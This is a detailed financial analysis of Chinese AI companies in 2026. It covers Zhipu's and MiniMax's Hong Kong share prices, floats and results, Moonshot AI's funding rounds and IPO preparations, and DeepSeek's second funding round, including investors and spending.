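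Hong Kong's rules probably explain the timing, since they generally stop a newly listed company from issuing more shares for six months. As a result, the placement and the cornerstone shares arrived in the same week, raising the potential supply of tradable shares from 17.4 million to almost 63 million. The placement alone was larger than the whole supply before 8 July.

Zhipu's share price then fell sharply. *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), links to the paper's reports that the shares fell more than 9% on 14 July and more than 16% on 17 July. By 20 July they were at HK$890.50, 44% below what the placement's investors had paid a week earlier. At that price, Zhipu was worth about $53 billion, slightly more than DeepSeek was in June.

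The new supply is one plausible cause of the fall, but others fit the same dates. Chinese technology shares were falling more widely. *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) described losses across chip designers, equipment makers and materials suppliers on 13 July. Competition from Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, could also have reduced the sales investors expected from GLM-5.2, but the only evidence linking it to the fall is the timing.

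The recovery suggests that the additional shares were not the only reason the price fell. The share price jumped by almost 30% during trading on 21 July and stood at HK$1,230 by 1 September, according to Yicai's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). The additional shares were still there, so if they alone had driven the price down, it should have stayed down.

### The autumn fall and the price in December

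Zhipu's shares lost almost half their value between 1 September and 9 October, when Google Finance's *Z.AI Co Ltd* showed a price of HK$641.50. They had roughly halved again by 20 November, when they fell 10% to HK$323.60 during trading, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026).

Zhipu raised more money during the first of these falls. Its share count grew by about 22 million between the end of August and 9 October, and it issued a large convertible bond in September or October. The new shares were less than 5% of the total, too few for dilution alone to explain a fall of nearly 50%. The sale may have hurt the price more by leading investors to conclude that Zhipu needed more cash so soon after July or thought its own shares were expensive, though this is a guess based on the timing.

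Competition was also increasing. The Standard's *China’s Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) named Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot among the rivals putting pressure on Zhipu. AI shares fell worldwide at the end of October, when Intel lost almost 29% in a day. When Zhipu fell 10% on 20 November, other Hong Kong technology stocks also fell that morning, including the games company NetEase, which was down almost 18%.

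Zhipu's shares were up 15% at HK$395.20 in trading on 8 December, the latest price available (第一财经, *港股AI概念股走高 智谱大涨15%*, 2026). That implies a close of about HK$344 on 7 December. The shares had fallen by more than 5% that day (盖, *全线上涨，腾讯、阿里、美团、小米等齐涨*, 2026), so they must have closed at roughly HK$362 on Friday 4 December.

Zhipu was worth about $23 billion on 4 December, $21 billion on 7 December and $25 billion during trading on 8 December. It had fallen almost 90% from its June peak. Investors who bought at the offer price in January and kept their shares still had about three times their money.

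### How much of Zhipu's value is untraded

Zhipu's November filing with the exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), shows 263.1 million shares that trade in Hong Kong and 224.5 million that are not listed anywhere. The unlisted shares make up 46% of the company, or about HK$81 billion of its HK$177 billion market value at the 4 December price.

The proportion was 51% in January. It has fallen only because Zhipu issued new listed shares. The number of unlisted shares has not changed.

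The free float is smaller than the listed 54%. About 178 million of the listed shares belonged to pre-listing investors, who can't sell until January 2027. That left roughly 85 million shares, or 17% of the company, available to trade at the end of November. This is more than four times the proportion in June, which should make it harder for a few buyers to move the December price. January's expiry will be much larger than July's and could roughly triple the supply of tradable shares.

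### Did scarce shares inflate the prices?

Several facts support the argument that scarcity inflated the prices. The free floats were tiny, and high borrowing costs kept most short sellers out. Index funds then had to buy from the same small pool of shares. Zhipu's shares were also far cheaper in December, when about 17% of them were tradable, than in June.

A shortage of shares can't explain why Zhipu's stock rose so much more than MiniMax's, because MiniMax's free float was almost as small. By 29 May, MiniMax's share price was about 2.5 times its first-day close, while Zhipu's was 15 times. Even Dolphin Research, which thinks investors were paying for the scarcity of highly capable models, wrote that this scarcity was not enough to explain Zhipu's June rise.

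The events of July are mixed evidence on whether Zhipu's share price was artificial. The shares rose when the lock-up ended, but the cornerstone investors' pledges probably kept many of the newly tradable shares off the market. The placement is harder to reconcile with a purely artificial price, because it was larger than the previous free float and still found buyers at HK$1,588, but those buyers had lost about 77% by 4 December.

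The scarcity of shares probably magnified the effect of news more than it created value. Very few holders were selling when good news about GLM-5.2 came out, so Zhipu's price jumped by a third in one day and by 42% during another. Scarcity also magnified the falls on bad news. This would explain why both companies' shares swung so much and why the swings differed, since Zhipu had the more exciting news.

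### MiniMax's shares

MiniMax's market value fell from HK$264 billion ($34 billion) on 29 May to HK$124 billion ($16 billion) on 12 June, when its shares closed at HK$396. Unlike Zhipu, it did not recover to a new high that month. On 23 June, the day after Zhipu's record, Zhipu fell more than 15% and MiniMax more than 8%, according to a report linked from 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股短线走高，MINIMAX涨逾15%，智谱涨逾5%* (2026).

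MiniMax's cornerstone investors had bought HK$2.7 billion of shares in its listing, more than half of the total, and were also free to sell in early July. Like Zhipu, MiniMax sold new shares as soon as the six months were over. It announced a placement on 10 July at HK$268 a share, a third below the 12 June close. That price valued MiniMax at HK$94 billion ($12 billion) including the new shares, less than at the end of its first day of trading.

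MiniMax's placement was much larger than Zhipu's relative to the size of the company. MiniMax issued 35.6 million shares, more than it had sold in its listing, and they made up about 10% of its total shares after the placement. Zhipu's July placement made up about 4% of its total but raised more than three times as much money.

About 23% of MiniMax's shares do not trade. These are 81.1 million class B shares, part of a structure that gives some owners extra votes. As a proportion of the company's total value, MiniMax's untraded shares are about half of Zhipu's.

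MiniMax's price remained volatile through the summer, with gains of more than 14% during trading on 21 August and more than 16% on 31 August. In December it rose sharply, as Zhipu's had in June. It gained about 19% on 3 December and more than 17% on 4 December, after being up by over 40% earlier that day. 每日经济新闻's *香港恒生指数收跌1.17%，恒生科技指数跌1.38%* (2026) linked the second rise to M4, a new model with about three trillion parameters that runs on Chinese-made chips.

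MiniMax's shares rose almost 12% on 7 December, bringing their gain over three trading days to more than 50%. The evidence that M4 caused the rise is again its timing, but the rise was probably specific to MiniMax, because on 4 December the broader market was falling and Zhipu gained only about 2%.

### Revenue and losses

Both companies published unaudited results for the first half of 2026 in late August. The table converts Zhipu's figures at the rate used in its announcement, about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

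| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan ($142 million) | $116.6 million |
| Growth from a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross profit as a share of revenue | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 2.13 billion yuan ($317 million) | $296.9 million |
| Loss | 2.07 billion yuan ($308 million) | $358.0 million |
| Adjusted loss | 1.96 billion yuan ($292 million) | $293.0 million |

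Zhipu and MiniMax both reported smaller losses, with MiniMax's down 11%, but the improvement came from accounting. Before the listings, early investors held shares with special rights, such as the right to demand their money back, so the companies had to record the shares as debts. Whenever the shares rose in value, the debt grew and the companies booked a loss, although they had paid nothing. The listings converted them into ordinary shares, which eliminated nearly all of that loss.

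The adjusted figures exclude these changes, along with listing costs and share-based pay. On that measure, Zhipu's loss grew by 12% and MiniMax's more than doubled. The two adjusted losses are almost identical in dollars, but Zhipu earned more revenue.

Most of the money went on developing models. Each company spent more than twice its revenue on research and development, and serving customers used up most of that revenue. Zhipu's gross margin fell from 50% to 26.4% because online access is less profitable than the installation projects Zhipu used to depend on. The online business's margin rose from slightly below zero to 24.6%.

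Consumer apps supplied 70% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 37% a year later, even though revenue from them doubled to $42.6 million. Most of its revenue now comes from businesses and developers who pay to use its models, which makes MiniMax a more direct competitor of Zhipu and DeepSeek than it was when it listed.

### Later fundraising and the Shanghai plan

Zhipu had about 4 billion yuan in cash at the end of June, enough for roughly a year at its current rate of loss. It also owed 1.4 billion yuan for computing services, more than its revenue for the half-year. The July placement raised another 27 billion yuan, enough for several years, by selling about 4% of the company's stock while its shares were expensive.

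Zhipu raised another 20.14 billion yuan, or about $3 billion, through a convertible bond that pays no interest and falls due in 2027. Until then, the lenders may exchange it for about 26.4 million shares at HK$892.50 each. At the price on 8 December, those shares would be worth less than half of what the lenders are owed. Unless the share price more than doubles, Zhipu will have to repay the money.

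Zhipu raised about $7.5 billion from its listing, July placement and bond, slightly more than DeepSeek raised in its June round. That total excludes any money from the 22 million shares Zhipu issued in the autumn.

MiniMax raised HK$9.5 billion from its placement and HK$6.5 billion from a convertible bond two days later, about $2 billion in total. It already had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets. The bond pays no interest, falls due in 2027 and converts at HK$335 a share, 25% above the placement price.

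Zhipu plans a second listing in Shanghai. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), published on 1 June, set out a plan to apply to the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. A shares trade in yuan on the mainland, where some investors cannot easily buy Hong Kong stocks. The listing would raise new money and probably allow owners of the 224.5 million unlisted shares to trade them there, though they might first face another lock-up.

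## Moonshot AI's funding rounds

Moonshot AI raised money four times between December 2025 and July 2026, and its valuation rose from $4.3 billion to $35 billion. It reportedly closed a fifth round by early October at a valuation of about $50 billion. Moonshot was the most valuable of China's private AI startups until June, when DeepSeek closed its first round at a much higher valuation.

### The rounds from December to July

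| Round | Amount | Valuation | Pre-money or post-money | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | unclear | IDG Capital, Alibaba, Tencent |
| February 2026 | over $700 million | over $10 billion | unclear | Alibaba, Tencent, 5Y Capital |
| May 2026 | about $2 billion | $20 billion | post-money | Meituan's investment arm, China Mobile, CPE |
| July 2026 | over $3.5 billion | $35 billion | post-money | National AI Industry Investment Fund and others |
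| October 2026 | unknown | about $50 billion | probably pre-money | unknown |

Moonshot AI raised $500 million in December at a valuation of $4.3 billion, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*. In January, CNBC's sources said a new round would value the company at $4.8 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That equals the December valuation plus the $500 million raised, so the December figure may have been pre-money. If so, the January valuation was no higher than the company's value after the December round.

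By February the reported valuation had more than doubled. CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* describes a round of more than $700 million, led by existing investors. It also mentions a second round, already under way, with a target valuation of $10 billion to $12 billion. The $10 billion in the headline could be the valuation agreed in the first round or the one sought in the second.

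Moonshot was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion in late March, according to BroadChain's *Kimi母公司月之暗面(Moonshot AI)考虑香港IPO,已接洽中金、高盛* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. It raised about $2 billion at a post-money valuation of $20 billion, which implies a pre-money valuation of $18 billion. The price probably did not change between March and May, even though the headline valuation rose.

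SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026) treated that round as complete on 7 May. A month later, Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) described it as still about to close. Moonshot was already seeking another $1 billion to $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, which TechNode identified as pre-money.

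The July round closed slightly above that asking price. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO* gives a pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion, which became $35 billion with the $3.5 billion raised. Later coverage cites both figures as the company's valuation in the round. The $45.2 billion in the headline of *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) is the same $35 billion in Singapore dollars.

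### Did the $50 billion round close?

Bloomberg reported on 6 October that Moonshot had closed its last private round at a valuation of about $50 billion. Other outlets carried the report, including 凤凰网科技 (*月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市*, 2026). Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, and Moonshot did not respond to its questions during China's National Day holiday. The closing is credible, but the company has not confirmed it.

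The round's terms are less certain, because the coverage doesn't give the amount raised, name the investors or specify whether the $50 billion valuation includes the new money. Moonshot had been seeking a pre-money valuation of $50 billion since July. It was still raising at that price on 2 September, according to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, although it had told investors that the round would close on 27 August. If Moonshot got that price, its post-money valuation was above $50 billion. The prospectus for its planned listing should eventually settle the question, because Hong Kong requires companies to describe recent private share sales.

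### Raising money several times a year

Moonshot raised about $6.2 billion in three rounds from February to July, selling roughly 7%, 10% and 10% of the company. Earlier shareholders who did not buy more shares saw their stakes shrink by about a quarter over the three rounds. If Moonshot had raised the $6.2 billion at once at a pre-money valuation of $4.3 billion, the new investors would have received 59% of the company.

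Raising money in stages also carried a risk, because Moonshot had to find investors again every few months and a disappointing model could have made the next round smaller or lowered its valuation. It reduced this risk by starting each search early. In June it opened talks on the next round before closing the previous one, and in July it began seeking a $50 billion valuation as soon as it had raised money at $35 billion.

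Moonshot needed the money mainly for computing power. LatePost points out that AI companies differ from ordinary software companies because every additional use of a model takes computing time. Higher sales therefore increase the need for chips.

### Which prices came from new bidders

A price that existing backers set among themselves is weaker evidence of a company's value than one that many new investors accept. If an investor who owns 30% of a company overpays by $10 million for new shares, the earlier shareholders gain that $10 million, so $3 million of it comes back to the investor. A newcomer would lose the full $10 million. A high price also raises the reported value of the backer's existing shares, which a fund manager can show to its own investors.

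Existing backers know the company better than outsiders and risk money when they buy more, so their participation shows confidence in the business. It is weaker evidence of what other investors would pay.

The role of existing shareholders is clearest in the February round, which three of them led. The price they set looks reasonable in hindsight, because investors in the May round accepted a pre-money valuation of $18 billion. China Mobile, the state-owned phone company, and CPE, a private equity firm, appear to have been new investors in May. It is less clear whether Meituan, the food delivery group whose investment arm led that round, already held shares.

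The July price has the best support. Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion. 金融界's *月之暗面秘密交表港交所启动IPO 投前估值500亿美元* (2026) reports that orders were more than three times the target and that Moonshot closed the round early. A state fund that also bought into DeepSeek was reportedly among the lead investors. Such a fund may invest for reasons other than profit, but it cannot account for all of the demand.

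Judging the October price in this way requires knowing who bought the shares. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round* reports that investors in that round wanted shares before a possible listing. The price they paid therefore depended partly on what they expected stock-market investors to pay a few months later.

### New models and rising revenue

Moonshot released K2.5 in January, K2.6 in April and K3 on 17 July. K2.5 was more popular than models from DeepSeek and Google on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Wang Xinyu, a partner at Meituan's investment arm, said Moonshot's ARR passed $100 million in early March and $200 million in April. Wang is one of the few named sources for these figures, but Wang's firm had an interest in making Moonshot look successful. *月之暗面或最快6个月内完成港股上市* (李, 2026) reported that ARR had passed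 $300 million by mid-June.

Much of the growth came from foreign customers. Sacra reports that foreign revenue overtook domestic revenue in February. Moonshot needed the new customers because Kimi's monthly users had fallen from more than 20 million to about 9 million by the end of 2025 as DeepSeek gained users.

Moonshot was valued at $20 billion in May and sought a valuation of $30 billion in June. This 50% increase was in line with the growth of its ARR, which rose by about 50% between April and June. Both valuations were roughly 100 times ARR.

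Moonshot's daily sales rose sixfold after it released K3, according to KrASIA. Part of the increase probably came from higher prices, because Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens (pieces of text) that K3 produced, compared with $4 for K2.6. Demand still exceeded what Moonshot could serve, and on 19 July the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions.

Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion*, attributes investors' enthusiasm in July largely to K3. The model seems to have affected the amount raised more than the valuation. Moonshot was already seeking a pre-money valuation of $30 billion in June, over a month before K3's release, and it got $31.5 billion. K3's effect on the valuation is clearer in the next round, for which Moonshot immediately sought almost 60% more.

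### How reliable are the later revenue figures?

Moonshot has published no accounts. Its president, Zhang Yutong, wrote on social media on 18 July that ARR from business customers had grown severalfold since K3's release, but did not give an amount or a period. Later figures come from reports of what the company told investors. According to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), Moonshot told investors that ARR could reach $2 billion by the end of 2026, double August's $1 billion.

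*50 مليار دولار تقييم «Moonshot AI» الصينية* (البيان, 2026), citing Bloomberg, also gives revenue of $1 billion, but dates it to early October. If both dates are right, revenue had stopped growing for at least a month, and Moonshot would have to double it in the remaining three months to reach its target. Bloomberg may have repeated the latest figure it had. Even so, competition makes the target harder to reach. Sacra notes that newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have overtaken K3 on benchmarks.

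LatePost explains that some companies count only regular subscriptions in annual recurring revenue (ARR), while others annualize all recent income, including one-off projects. More than 70% of Moonshot's revenue in the summer came from customers who pay to access its models through an API, which lets other software use them. Those customers can cut their spending as soon as a better or cheaper model appears.

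The $50 billion valuation was about 50 times Moonshot's ARR of $1 billion, half the spring multiple. Moonshot sought the same valuation in July and September, even though its revenue had grown quickly between the two months. Investors may have doubted that the surge after K3 would last. Zhipu's shares were also far below their June peak, which made it harder to justify a higher price for a company about to list on the same exchange.

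### From staying private to preparing a listing

In his December 2025 letter defending private funding, Yang Zhilin also wrote that Moonshot had no urgent need to go public and held more than 10 billion yuan ($1.45 billion) in cash. He planned to spend new funds on computing power, K3 and rewards for staff.

Events partly supported Yang. Moonshot raised $6.2 billion privately from February to July, not far below the $7.5 billion Zhipu raised from its listing, July placement and convertible bond. Moonshot also avoided a daily share price during a volatile year. But by March, less than three months after Yang's letter, it was already talking to the banks CICC and Goldman Sachs about a Hong Kong listing. The talks did not contradict the letter, because Yang had only ruled out listing soon.

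The main obstacle was the company's legal structure. Moonshot had a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which made it easier for foreign funds to invest. In this arrangement, known as a red-chip structure, a company registered abroad controls the business in China, sometimes through contracts instead of shares. Chinese regulators had become stricter about it. Moonshot first sought an exemption, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), but in May it told shareholders that it would dismantle the structure.

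In July Moonshot asked its shareholders to approve a listing. *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that the company had decided the time was right once its ARR reached $300 million, before K3 came out. At the end of the month Moonshot's main Chinese company became a joint-stock company, the legal form it needed to sell shares to the public.

Moonshot applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong in early September, LatePost reported. The company declined to comment, though it had earlier denied a report that it would file in August, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). Its reported fundraising target rose from about $3 billion in September to as much as $5 billion in October. Moonshot was also considering a second listing in Shanghai because it needed cash and many companies were waiting to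 list in Hong Kong, according to Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026).

By mid-November Moonshot was still private and aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027. The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 November that Moonshot was still winding up the Cayman company. Moonshot planned to buy back early investors' shares and have them put the money into its main Chinese company.

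Several things could delay the listing or lower its price. Chinese agencies have reportedly opened data-security investigations involving Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026). A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, and Anthropic accused it of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A large block of Zhipu shares also becomes tradable in January 2027, and heavy selling could reduce what investors will pay for similar companies such as Moonshot.

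### When Moonshot led the private companies

After Zhipu and MiniMax went public in January, Moonshot had the highest agreed valuation of any private AI startup in China, and its lead was clear once its reported valuation passed $10 billion in February. But DeepSeek had no agreed valuation until June, and it may have been worth more than Moonshot all along.

In mid-April, DeepSeek's first reported asking price of $10 billion was well below the $18 billion that Moonshot was seeking. By early May, investors expected DeepSeek's round to value it at $45 billion, more than twice Moonshot's figure. DeepSeek did not pass Moonshot by agreed price until the round closed in mid-June.

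Moonshot's most recent funding round valued it at $20 billion, so DeepSeek's best-supported valuation of $51.8 billion was about 2.6 times as high. Coverage at the time suggested a smaller gap. Jiang's comparison used a $30 billion valuation for Moonshot, but nobody had yet invested at that price.

Moonshot may have regained the lead for a few weeks in the autumn. DeepSeek was still raising its second round when Moonshot's round at a $50 billion valuation was reported, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). DeepSeek's June valuation of 351 billion yuan was about $52 billion at October's exchange rate. If Moonshot's $50 billion valuation was pre-money, raising more than about $2.4 billion would have put it ahead of DeepSeek. DeepSeek then regained a clear lead with its second round, which valued it at more than $90 billion.

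## DeepSeek's second funding round, July to November 2026

DeepSeek began talks on a second funding round in mid-July 2026, about a month after closing the first. By the end of October it had raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), twice as much as in June, at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* gives a post-money valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) and calls the round the largest venture financing of any Chinese AI company. DeepSeek has not published the terms, but its entries in China's business register suggest a slightly lower valuation of about 605 billion yuan ($90 billion).

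### A fixed price and a growing target

One of Jiang's sources said DeepSeek returned to investors so soon because it had accepted only a few selected backers in June, and others still wanted to invest. *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (Li, 2026) gives rising computing costs as the reason. The two explanations are compatible, since investor demand made a quick second round possible and DeepSeek could spend the money on computing.

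The Information reported in July that DeepSeek wanted to raise 50 billion yuan. Jiang's sources put the pre-money valuation at about $70 billion, and later reports put it at 500 billion yuan, or about $74 billion. DeepSeek planned to sign the deals in late August, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026). But the talks paused, as 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) describes, and continued into October.

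The target then rose to 80 billion yuan and later to about 100 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). On 22 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that the round had closed, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), while Reuters' sources expected it to close within days. On 30 October, The Information reported a final total of 105.5 billion yuan.

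The pre-money valuation stayed at 500 billion yuan while the amount raised roughly doubled to 105.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek met the extra demand by selling 17.4% of the company, instead of the 9.1% that 50 billion yuan would have bought. The larger sale alone added 55.5 billion yuan to the post-money valuation.

DeepSeek could probably have asked for a higher valuation. The Information reported that DeepSeek enlarged the round because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and because it wanted protection in case AI investment was a bubble. A company worried about a bubble has good reason to raise more cash at an acceptable valuation rather than wait for a higher one.

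### The valuation from the business register

On 17 November DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.4475 million to 19.9187 million yuan, TMTPost reported. The increase of 3.4712 million yuan is 17.43% of the new total, so investors in the round bought that share of the company. Nearly all of it went to a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek.

The register shows how many shares DeepSeek issued, but not what the investors paid for them. The amount raised comes from the press. Dividing the press figure by the share from the register gives the post-money valuation:

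105.5 billion yuan ÷ 0.1743 = 605 billion yuan, or about $90 billion

Tencent's purchase implies the same valuation. The company reportedly paid 10 billion yuan, and the register shows that it holds 9.5653% of the partnership, or 1.651% of DeepSeek. At that price, all of DeepSeek is worth about 605.5 billion yuan, which matches the reported pre-money valuation of 500 billion plus the 105.5 billion raised.

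The widely reported 615.5 billion yuan is therefore about 10 billion too high, unless it includes something the register leaves out, possibly staff options. 动察Beating describes a similar addition in June, when DeepSeek set aside new options worth about 17.5 billion yuan and some people added them to the pre-money valuation. The press was already reporting the 615.5 billion figure in October, before the register changed, and 东方财富网's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* (2026) attributes it to people with knowledge of the deal. The gap is under 2%, too small to affect DeepSeek's rank.

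The partnership's 17.265% leaves about 0.16% of DeepSeek unaccounted for. At the round's price, those shares would have cost about 980 million yuan, the amount the National AI Industry Investment Fund paid in June. The Information reported that the fund invested the same sum again, so it probably bought the shares directly, as it had the first time.

The price of a DeepSeek share rose about 42% in four months. The company was worth about 351 billion yuan after the June round, and the second round's investors valued the same shares at 500 billion before adding their own money. The headline post-money valuation rose about 73%, but much of the difference is the new cash.

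### A much wider group of investors

Hangzhou Chengyan has 31 outside partners, while nine outside investors or groups of related funds took part in June. The table lists the six largest investors and the others that returned from the first round. The percentages come from register data published by the STAR Market Daily. The second-round amounts are calculated from those percentages and the total reported in the press, and match the individual sums The Information reported.

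| Investor | Share of the partnership | Second round (billion yuan) | First round (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.57% | 10 | 10 |
| CATL (three funds) | 9.57% | 10 | 5 |
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8 | none |
| Citic Securities | 7.65% | 8 | none |
| Monolith | 7.17% | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Fund linked to China Life (insurance) | 4.78% | 5 | none |
| Loyal Valley Capital | 3.35% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
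| Shixiang | 3.35% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| IDG Capital | 3.32% | 3.5 | 3 |
| NetEase | 2.39% | 2.5 | 3 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | outside the partnership | about 1 | about 1 |

The five largest investors supplied 41% of the money in the second round. In June the five largest outside investors had supplied 78% of the outside money. Newcomers supplied about 61% of the second round. They included Meituan, China Telecom, the phone maker Vivo and the appliance maker Midea, which each invested about 3 billion yuan. The social media company Xiaohongshu and the carmaker Geely invested about 1 billion each. JD.com, which had invested 3 billion yuan in June, is not among the partners.

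More companies have a stake than this list shows. Thirteen listed companies, including the drinks chain Mixue and Zijin Mining, put money into Monolith's fund.

State-owned investors supplied 27% of the round, up from 2% in June, according to The Information. Amounts derived from the register give the same percentage if a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC counts as state-owned. Some of these investors may have had policy goals as well as financial ones, which makes their money weaker evidence of DeepSeek's value.

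Most of the industrial investors cared mainly about working with DeepSeek, the STAR Market Daily reported, and some internet companies in the round plan to do business with it. CATL is trying to sell more power equipment to AI data centres, and DeepSeek is building a very large one. An investor that expects orders or access to technology can accept a higher price than a fund that earns money only from its shares.

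But eight venture capital and private equity firms, including Boyu, CPE and IDG, paid the same price. They invested about 31 billion yuan, as much as all the outside investors had in June. Liang does not appear to have bought shares this time, and his management company holds only 0.0001% of the partnership. The October price is therefore much better supported than the June price, which depended partly on the founder's own 20 billion yuan.

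### Votes, lock-ups and other terms

Investors in the partnership again have no votes in DeepSeek, according to 郑, and a company that Liang controls is again the general partner.

The sale reduced Liang's economic stake from about 82% to about 67%. But if he votes the shares of both partnerships, his share of the votes rose from about 90% to about 92%, because the few shareholders who vote for themselves now own a smaller part of the company.

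The lock-up appears to be shorter than in the first round. 动察Beating reports that if DeepSeek applies for a listing by the end of 2026, second-round investors could sell as early as 2029, while first-round investors would have to wait until 2031. The 2029 date matches a Chinese rule that investors who buy new shares within a year before a listing application must keep them for three years. The earlier exit could explain part of the 42% rise, but probably only a little, because investors got no obvious discount in June for accepting a five-year lock-up.

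First-round investors had also received rights to financial information and to priority in later rounds, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). A person close to the second deal told the STAR Market Daily that the June investors got the first allocations.

Some new investors asked for better terms through their fund managers, but almost nothing was negotiable. DeepSeek also checked who was behind the funds and rejected one investor that several fund managers had been competing to sign up. A state-owned investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to join such a structure.

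These accounts come from anonymous people in the deal, but they are consistent with the doubling of the target and suggest that demand again exceeded supply. However, DeepSeek gave participants little information about itself, so the price is better evidence of how much investors want the shares than of what the business will earn.

### Revenue and losses

Investors knew some of the main financial figures. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* relied on two people with knowledge of the accounts. The table also includes details of that report taken from 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026).

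| | 2025 (12 months) | January to July 2026 (7 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 48 million yuan | 475 million yuan |
| Net loss | 935 million yuan | 715 million yuan |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion yuan | 11 billion yuan |

DeepSeek's average monthly loss grew from about 78 million yuan to 102 million. In *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍*, 张 describes the loss as narrowing, but that compares a seven-month total with a twelve-month total.

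DeepSeek is also spending faster than the loss suggests. Its infrastructure bill, which covers rented servers, chips and other equipment, was 23 times its revenue. Companies normally spread the cost of a chip over the years they use it, so most of the money spent on equipment is not yet counted in the loss.

Selling access to its models is profitable for DeepSeek before research and other overheads. The company kept 82.9% of its API revenue after the direct cost of providing the service. The figure for the whole company was 44.6%, probably because DeepSeek also pays to run a free chatbot.

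The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported on 24 September that annualized revenue had more than doubled from less than $500 million a few months earlier. At the new rate, DeepSeek would earn about $83 million a month, more than it had earned from January to July. The second round valued the company at about 90 times its new annualized revenue.

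Higher prices alone could explain the doubling. On 17 August DeepSeek raised the price of its flagship model, V4-Pro, from $0.87 per million output tokens to $3.96 at busy times and $1.98 at other times. Even the lower new price was more than twice the old one. Liang told investors that the increase had not driven customers away, but that does not show that they were using the models more. DeepSeek may be able to charge more, since Moonshot's K3 cost $15 for the same amount of output.

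Some investors told the Chinese magazine Caijing that current cash flow is a poor guide to the price of an AI developer, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元* (2026). They looked instead at how good its future models might be and whether it could reach human-level AI. But this reasoning could justify almost any price, including one far above or below 500 billion yuan.

Zhipu's shares fell by 60% between 7 July and 9 October, yet DeepSeek's investors did not get a lower price than the one discussed in July. DeepSeek's rising revenue is a reasonable explanation. Another possible explanation is that a negotiated price changes only when someone reopens the negotiation, and investors competing for a place in the round lacked the bargaining power to do so.

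### Spending on chips and staff

DeepSeek spent about 1.6 billion yuan a month on AI infrastructure from January to July. At that rate, the roughly 156 billion yuan from its two rounds would last about eight years, so the company must expect to spend much faster.

DeepSeek's largest known project is a data centre in Ulanqab, in the northern region of Inner Mongolia. 动察Beating reports that the site will draw around a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and hold at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei can initially supply only about 16,000 of them and has raised its prices, so DeepSeek may have trouble turning its money into computing power quickly. The earliest it could train a model on the chips is the end of 2026.

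Larger models are one reason for the expansion. An industry analyst cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) believes DeepSeek is already training models with more than two trillion parameters. The analyst expects most leading Chinese models to reach five to eight trillion next year, which could increase computing spending several-fold.

The money is also for recruiting and keeping staff, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026). DeepSeek had about 300 employees in early September, when it announced plans to hire another 150. Its technical report on V4 marked ten of almost 300 authors as having left. Wang Bingxuan, a main author of its first large model, went to Tencent, and Guo Daya, a core researcher on its R1 model, went to ByteDance.

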